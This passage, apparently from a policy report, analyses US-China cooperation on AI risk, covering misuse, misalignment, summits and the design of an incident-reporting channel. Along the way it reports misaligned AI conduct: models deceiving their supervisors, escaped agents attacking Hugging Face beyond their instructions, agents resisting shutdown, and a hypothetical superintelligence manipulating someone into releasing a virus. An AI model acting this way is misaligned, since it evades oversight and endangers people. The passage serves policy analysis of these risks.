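Two Chinese contributors explain why the subject is politically easier. Qi Haotian writes that preventing such harm is not a concession to a rival, because each country would be protecting itself. Zheng Lefeng adds that neither country would have to restrain its own AI development, since the aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from third parties. In the formula, even a government with a high k has little to subtract, because stopping a terrorist gives the rival little it could use against that government.

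Joint work is harder on misalignment than on misuse. Reducing misalignment means changing how a country's own companies build their models, and perhaps slowing those companies down. An American laboratory that told Chinese researchers how its model deceives its supervisors would also be revealing a weakness that an attacker might exploit. If the joint research succeeded, both countries would have models that follow orders more reliably, and such models are more useful to an army.

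Officials find it easiest to agree on the danger of misuse, but research on it may be the most sensitive. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires specialist knowledge that governments keep secret, which is one reason McGurk and colleagues rate evaluations as riskier than protocols. They think cooperating on evaluations of systems that monitor and control AI carries fewer of the risks of testing the models themselves. Some work on misalignment is therefore comparatively safe to share, though politically difficult.

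To act together against a common enemy, the United States and China have to agree on who the enemy is. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists, but China still calls it a terrorist organisation. If Chinese police asked an American company what a Uyghur activist had typed into its chatbot, the company would have good reason to refuse. Qi recommends starting with narrow cases such as attacks on hospitals or banks, where the two governments are less likely to disagree.

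Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor, doubts that technical measures will be enough. Computers and biological laboratories are harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because they don't need large, distinctive sites, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He sees promise in screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA, but he expects such efforts to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose.

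Loss of control hardly appears in these essays, but this is weak evidence that the participants neglect it, because they were assigned to write about non-state actors. O'Hanlon mentions the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's fear that a superintelligent system could manipulate a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Investigators who caught that person would probably treat the case as terrorism. If countries had designed their cooperation only for misuse, they could then punish the culprit and leave the model running.

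### From safety to security

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to study the dangers of AI. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The new remit stressed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

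In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models that autumn as part of this work.

Both remits fit the threat view because they prioritise dangers from hostile people, and the American one includes investigating foreign AI. CAISI can still improve safety in this role, because its reports on Chinese models are public, so the Chinese developers can read them. But a public report describing foreign AI as dangerous is a less inviting start to cooperation than a private warning about a fault, of the kind British inspectors gave Huawei.

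The change of names is weaker evidence that security agencies had taken over. In the United States, dislike of regulation was at least as important a reason for the change. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the administration avoided the word "safety", and quotes Vice President JD Vance's remark that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, announcing the new centre, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation.

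The British institute also kept working on misalignment. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. A security label can protect such work if officials accept that losing control of a model is a danger to the state.

China has remained outside the institutes' international network, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Distrust was one obstacle, and another was that China then had no single institute that could have joined. In February 2025 Chinese organisations presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart. It is a network that includes Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

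Being left out of the network deprives China of contacts more than tools. The network's first joint test used software from Britain and Singapore, and Chinese researchers can download the British program, Inspect, without joining. But they miss the meetings where members compare results and discover why two laboratories got different answers from the same model. Researchers who have never worked together will find it harder to start during a crisis, as American and Pakistani nuclear experts found.

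### Keep the lead and bargain from strength

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way to combine rivalry with caution on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers should slow down because AI has begun to help build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

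1. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it with almost the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic CEO Amodei wants to slow AI development without losing America's lead. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). He also wanted Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, act against smugglers and keep Chinese companies from remotely using computing power in other countries (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

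There is a serious case for securing a lead before negotiating. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, the slowdown might merely change who built the most dangerous systems. A secure lead would let the careful side take its time and give the other side a reason to negotiate. Zelikow and colleagues argued in 2024 that the United States should work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in advanced AI. Anthropic takes a similar position in a pair of scenarios for 2028, describing the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial and warning against squandering it.

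Chinese state media responded within two days. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global AI governance. It added that leaving China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. China Daily compared the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily also argued that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes shared risks harder to manage.

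The charge that Amodei excludes China is only partly fair. His third step concerns governments like China's, and he says the steps need not happen in order. According to The New Indian Express, his essay describes four levels of possible agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a complete pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the new incident hotline between the US and Chinese governments and repeats that the United States should pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls".

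Still, the Chinese newspapers identify a real problem. A Chinese official sees the plan as an offer to negotiate later, from a weaker position, with a country that is trying to weaken it further. The official may conclude that China should catch up first. American chip controls could then make China more determined to race, even as they reduce its ability to do so.

The New Indian Express makes this point using a model of a race between two countries. Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, developed the model. The outcome depends on how far apart the countries are, how large the winner's advantage is, how much harm a loss of control would do and how certain the countries are that there is a prize. Both may pause or both may race. They may also both prefer to pause but each fear that the other will cheat.

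According to the newspaper, Amodei assumes the remaining outcome in his essay, in which the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it expects a catastrophe to do more harm, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sending Beijing evidence about accidents would be more useful than imposing another export rule. This result depends on the model's assumptions, however, and in practice chip controls could still provide more time by slowing the sprint.

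Some American researchers want to compete while preparing to cooperate. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, developing verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties", and preparing options for diplomacy. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier appeal by Amodei, argues that if AI is as dangerous as he says, a coalition of democracies cannot govern it alone. It calls for the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big advance. That would give countries outside the coalition a voice, but the General Assembly cannot make an American or Chinese company open its data centres.

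### Cooperate on a few things now

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) proposes that the two countries share their methods of looking for dangers, but not their findings, without waiting for a secure lead. The essay appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in April, before the attack on Hugging Face.

To test whether a model helps people make dangerous substances, researchers put volunteers of varying skill in a secure laboratory, give some of them the model's help, and compare their work with that of volunteers who have only published literature. American and Chinese scientists could discuss how to keep the laboratory secure and which harmless substance could stand in for a dangerous one. But they would not share the prompts that got the model to help, or any biological knowledge that led to better results.

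Knight and Singer divide safeguards in a similar way. The two sides could discuss filters that check a model's answers from outside, or limits on what an agent may do, but not anything that required access to a model's inner workings. This division is useful for work on misuse, but it would hinder work on misalignment because researchers may have to look inside a model to find out whether it is hiding its aims.

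The plan also raises concerns about relative gains. Knight and Singer acknowledge that China has less technical capacity to measure and reduce catastrophic risks, so it would probably learn more from the exchange at first. They answer that China must invest more if cooperation is to be worthwhile. China has begun to do so. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 language models in seven areas of extreme risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several might deceive people strategically. What China learns would also protect people elsewhere, because its open-weight models are used all over the world.

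Knight and Singer's main precedent is gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. After protests from scientists around the world, China punished him, outlawed unapproved work of this kind and brought many of its rules close to Western ones, at least on paper. This shows that Chinese officials can respond to foreign criticism on safety. AI is a harder case because it has military uses. Edited babies offered no military advantage, so neither China nor Western governments had much reason to worry that the other side would gain more.

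There is also evidence that the two countries worry about similar things. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 44 American and Chinese documents in April 2024, including government policies, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. Bilingual researchers marked each passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, then graded how closely the two countries agreed. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Agreement was strong on some subjects, such as telling users how an AI system works.

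The study left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people. That makes the overlap more convincing, since a government has less reason to flatter foreigners in a domestic rule. But about two thirds of the documents were Chinese, the researchers did not formally measure how consistently they graded, and one of the main American sources was Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Both governments want reliable AI, but that doesn't guarantee they will work on it together, since each might prefer that only its own AI were reliable.

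The two positions are closer than their supporters' language suggests. Amodei would accept a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons with China, and Knight and Singer want the United States to keep competing fiercely. They differ mainly about timing. Amodei wants to secure the American lead while he seeks an agreement, whereas Knight and Singer want talks that don't depend on the rest of the US-China relationship. The modest projects both sides support, such as sharing information about incidents, need neither a large American lead nor much trust.

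### Is the framing to blame?

Remler and other sceptics would say that conflicting interests, rather than the threat view, limit joint work between the United States and China. The two countries disagree about Taiwan, chips and military power, and advanced AI could help either of them win a war.

The formula shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. A high k accurately describes each country's interests if the first to build very advanced AI would dominate the other. Otherwise, a high k comes from how people talk about AI. Both explanations predict that governments will refuse to share research, but they differ on what would change governments' minds.

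Some evidence favours the sceptics. After the attack on Hugging Face showed both governments what an escaped model could do, they agreed to a dialogue, even though Trump still talked about winning. But the two presidents had already called for more cooperation on AI in 2025, so the dialogue might have happened anyway.

Other evidence suggests that the framing itself has an effect. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that readers in China's technology community overwhelmingly supported him, and that people with the closest contact with American AI researchers are coming to see American safety warnings as anti-Chinese ideology. If so, Americans are making Chinese engineers less willing to believe them about misalignment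 by combining safety with rivalry. However, Liu works for a competitor of Anthropic, and online commenters are not a representative sample.

Scientific collaboration is also ambiguous evidence. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American researchers who write about AI safety, and it remained so as relations between the governments worsened. Perhaps academics cooperate because they don't see each other as threats. But their interests also differ from those of governments, since a professor gains from a good co-author and loses nothing if China's army becomes stronger.

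An experiment could better separate the two explanations. Researchers could give security officials in both countries the same proposal and vary only the introduction. Half would read about preventing accidents in AI laboratories, and half about the race with the other country. If the second group rejected the proposal much more often, the framing would explain the difference. Officials may answer a questionnaire differently from how they would act, though, so the result would still be uncertain.

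Records of actual decisions would be more convincing evidence of whether conflicting interests or framing limits joint work. If conflicting interests are the cause, we would expect officials to approve projects that reveal little and reject those that reveal a lot, whichever country is involved. If framing is the cause, we would expect them to reject harmless projects too, without identifying a secret that might leak or an ability the rival might gain. The end of American and Chinese nuclear exchanges in 1999 looks like an effect of framing, but the accusation that ended them also gave officials new reason to expect leaks.

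Writing a common definition of an AI incident would be a good test of whether governments reject joint work because of who the partner is, since protocols carry minimal risk in all four of the categories that McGurk and colleagues examined. Suppose two governments each required their own companies to report the same kinds of incident but refused to write the definition together. Neither could think reporting useless, since both would already be enforcing it, and a spy could learn almost nothing from the joint work. The refusal would be hard to explain except by who the other government was.

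## What the United States and China have agreed despite the threat view

By November 2026, the United States and China had discussed AI on and off since 2024 and had made several promises. None of the public promises limits how powerful a system either country may build, lets either country check what the other is doing, or commits their scientists to shared research. The two governments still had not published a common definition of an AI incident, though few joint projects would be easier.

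### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to explain how they managed AI's risks, hear how China did, and raise concerns about China's misuse of AI. They said in advance that they would not negotiate over export controls. The Chinese delegation protested against those controls and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for rules on AI.

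The Geneva talks produced no joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second round. The talks support Remler's complaint that Chinese diplomats use safety talks to attack export controls. They equally support Xiao's complaint about the Americans, because Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while it tightened those controls.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi made a more definite promise, that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included it in its own account of the meeting, so neither could easily disown it. But the promise required little change in American nuclear policy, which had included a similar rule since 2022.

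The Lima promise also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose that software analysing satellite data wrongly detects incoming missiles. A president with ten minutes to respond and no other source of information would formally control the decision, but the software would largely have determined it. Biden and Xi set no rules for such warning systems and no way to inspect them.

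### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. The two sides described its purpose differently, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman talked about AI governance and the common good of the international community, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" that would, above all, keep the most capable models away from non-state actors. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found a similar difference across the whole summit, which Washington presented as a set of deals and Beijing as a doctrine.

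Each side also told its own public that the other had agreed to talk out of weakness. Bessent said in New York on 23 June that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, and he put this above people's worries about safety and jobs, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. ifeng's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a Chinese report of the same speech, adds that he said China was willing to discuss AI only because America led. On that view, chip controls help bring about talks because they protect the lead. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

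A leader who says the other side asked for talks doesn't look soft for agreeing to them, so neither explanation is strong evidence of why the talks happened.

### Washington, September 2026

The United States and China held the first session of the new dialogue on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry said it took place within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, chaired the session.

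After the Beijing summit, Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, had advised the governments to discuss difficult subjects such as chip exports outside the AI talks, which he thought would then go better. Instead, the same officials were now dealing with AI risks and tariffs in the same set of meetings. That gave the dialogue powerful sponsors, but it also made it easier for either government to hold it back in a trade dispute.

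Bessent is a counterexample to the simple version of the argument, that people who see China as a threat refuse to deal with it. Less than two weeks before the talks, he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He then spent the weekend pressing for a line the two governments could use to warn each other.

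Trump and Xi agreed at a summit to set up an AI communication channel. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

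The fact sheet did not name the agencies that would run the channel or the incidents that would require its use, as Arab 48 notes. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors as possible triggers. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

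The two governments used different words for the subject. The White House said that both had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's announcement, described a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" and a channel for "AI-related incidents". The difference could matter in practice, because an ordinary model that shut down a hospital would have caused an AI-related incident, but hardly anyone would call that model superintelligent.

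### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November, Bessent made the most ambitious public statement about the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two governments to compare how they test their most capable models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

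An exchange of testing practices would go well beyond a warning line. It resembles Knight and Singer's proposal that the two countries share how they look for dangers but not what they find. However, Bessent was describing an exchange he expected, and he set out no programme for it.

Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Earlier controls dealt mainly with where chips were sold, so a Chinese company that could not import them could still train models by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. The new rule, one of the measures Amodei had called for in September, is meant to prevent this. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

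Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November despite the rule. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to the rest of the armed forces, but it is much less certain because no written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account reported by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He may have meant military AI too, but that sentence doesn't mention it.

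Bessent's description leaves the agreement's scope unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Many American and Chinese warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule about any military decision could forbid an AI system from controlling such a gun, but a rule about major military actions probably would not.

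The word "involved" is just as vague. Humans were also involved in the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered, where a person sometimes spent a few minutes approving what Claude had taken hours to prepare. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can act faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will accept a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

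United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported after the summit that both governments had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again as part of the trade talks. It is not yet clear whether that round went ahead. Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and they planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, so a tariff dispute could soon test whether the dialogue can survive when relations worsen.

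### What an incident channel needs

A government has to know about an AI accident before it can warn anyone else. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home.

The deadline for reporting an AI incident matters as much as the duty to report it. A 2025 California law generally gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to a state office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If a 15-day limit had applied, the company could have waited until 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. The state office would then have had to inform the US government before anyone could inform China's.

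Even an immediate report would have come days after the victim noticed the attack. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings, so that a country under attack can ask whether the other side's companies have lost control of something. The government receiving the question would need the power to make those companies search their records quickly.

The two sides also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Triolo suggests that they notify each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would mean fewer notifications, so each would be harder to ignore. But it could miss an agent that accidentally accessed a Chinese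 health database without damaging anything, which is the kind of accident that looks most like espionage.

A possible compromise is to have technical staff exchange notices about minor intrusions and to involve political leaders only in grave cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both presidents quickly. She separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. But the staff on duty may not know which they are seeing, so they should be able to send a warning before classifying the incident.

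A threshold is of little use if the two governments understand its terms differently. Liu Chong, who works at a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the governments develop shared terms for AI risks. "Loss of control", for example, could mean that an agent exceeded its instructions or that it resisted an attempt to shut it down. If Washington used the first, wider meaning and Beijing used the second, American officials would report cases that Chinese officials did not, and would soon suspect China of hiding accidents.

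Liu's proposal suggests that the idea of shared definitions is acceptable enough for a scholar at an institute affiliated with the ministry to put forward. It doesn't show that Chinese intelligence officers want shared definitions, because such a scholar can suggest things the ministry has no plan to adopt. Chen Yixin, who heads the ministry, left loss of control off his own list of AI risks in September.

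Someone on each side must also be able to understand a technical message and compare it with what defenders see on their own networks. Triolo expects that dedicated staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. On the American side, CAISI already has the expertise, but part of its job is to look for backdoors in Chinese models, so Chinese officials may hesitate to tell it about their accidents. Bessent and He can negotiate a channel, but technical staff would have to be available at any hour to interpret the logs of a runaway agent.

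Finally, the sender has to be able to protect its secrets, or it will stop sending warnings. Triolo thinks this will decide whether the channel survives periods of tension. A useful warning could briefly state which addresses the agent is using, which systems it has entered, whether it is still running and how to block it. It wouldn't need to include the model's parameters or explain how the agent escaped.

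If the agent broke in through an unrepaired software flaw, the victim would need to know about the flaw to fix it. But American systems could have the same flaw, and Chinese rules give the authorities early access to information about such flaws. An American official might reasonably wait to share that detail until American networks were safe, as the British inspectors did with a serious flaw in Huawei's equipment.

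Even a complete warning helps only if the other side believes it. The earlier example of an intrusion by American agents left a Chinese analyst thinking that there was a 60 per cent chance that it was deliberate. Suppose that Washington now sends a message saying that it was an accident. The analyst thinks Washington would send one after 80 per cent of real accidents, and after 10 per cent of deliberate operations as a cover story. The chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to

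(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16

If the analyst instead expects a cover story after half of all deliberate operations, the message achieves much less:

(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.48

The numbers are again invented, but they show why one lie from either government would damage the channel for both. They are also a reason to start with small incidents, where an honest warning does the sender little harm and the other side can check it afterwards.

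An AI channel would also work only if someone answered it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Military contacts have since improved. The armed forces' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and naval officers discussed safety at sea during the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But these contacts have depended on the state of political relations, and an AI channel would be most useful when relations were bad. The channel's scope and operation were still unclear by the time of the Shenzhen summit.

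### Does the threat view allow only warning lines?

A pessimist could conclude from this record that governments which see each other's AI as a threat can agree to little more than warning each other. New security measures have accompanied every meeting.

| Meeting | Security measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | The United States revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell some chips to Huawei | A week before |
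| Lima, November 2024 | The United States restricted exports of memory chips used in AI and blacklisted about 140 entities | Sixteen days after |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" technology theft; China blocked Meta's purchase of an AI company with Chinese founders | Shortly before |
| Washington, September 2026 | The FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of extracting data from American ones | About two weeks before |
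| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The United States restricted remote access to advanced chips | Three days before |

The table shows that the United States and China could take these measures and still hold talks. The timing isn't evidence that the meetings and the measures influenced each other, because the two countries take such measures so often that almost any meeting would fall close to one.

A spying scandal also failed to stop the talks. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his relationship with a woman whom American security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that secrets had been lost. According to Bessent, the presidents did not discuss the case. In 1999, by contrast, accusations of spying ended the exchanges between American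 and Chinese nuclear laboratories. One difference is that those exchanges brought weapons scientists together, while the AI dialogue has so far involved very little information worth stealing.

The United States and China have agreed to slightly more than warning lines. Their promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions concern how each country will behave, and the exchange of testing practices would be a modest form of technical cooperation if it happened. A government can keep the existing promises without revealing a secret or giving up an ability it wants. Limits on development would require it to give up such an ability, and verification would require it to reveal secrets.

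Trump's dislike of regulation could also explain why the United States and China have not agreed on limits to AI. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and he would probably oppose a treaty that restricted American companies even if he trusted Xi. But Biden was willing to regulate AI at home, and his administration also reached no agreement with China on limits or inspections. Rivalry therefore seems to matter whoever is president, although Biden negotiated when AI was less capable and had only a few months left in office after the Geneva talks.

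Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on for now. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. If he is right, the promised exchange of testing practices will achieve little, because it requires each government to teach its rival something useful.

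### Did fear of AI hacking start the talks?

On a more hopeful reading, fear of AI-driven hacking brought the two governments together. When the presidents met in Beijing in May, Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos from the public because hackers could exploit it, and Bessent wanted to keep such models from non-state actors. By September he was also worried about uncontrolled agents. That same month, Chen Yixin warned his own side about Mythos.

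Fear of hacking explains why the two countries chose an incident channel in September better than it explains why they began to talk. The Geneva talks took place almost a year before any model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, and the Lima promise was about nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to the new dialogue in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They also had other reasons to appear cooperative, since they were trying to extend a trade truce.

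Pressure may also have helped. Public accusations came shortly before the September agreement, as they had before the 2015 accord on commercial hacking. But in 2015 American officials had threatened sanctions specifically to get the hacking accord. In 2026 they accused Chinese laboratories of copying models, and the agreement that followed covered a different subject.

Cooperation also depends on whose hacking the governments fear. A criminal group with a stolen model, or an AI agent that nobody ordered to attack, threatens both countries, and a warning from one can help the other. Fear of the rival's own hackers leads to a different policy. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence against those models was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. He saw no conflict between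 that and the agreement on human control.

Fear of AI-driven hacking can therefore support both the incident channel and the chip rule. During a real attack, officials may not know for days what kind of attack it is. If they assume the worst meanwhile, they may retaliate against a government that was about to warn them.
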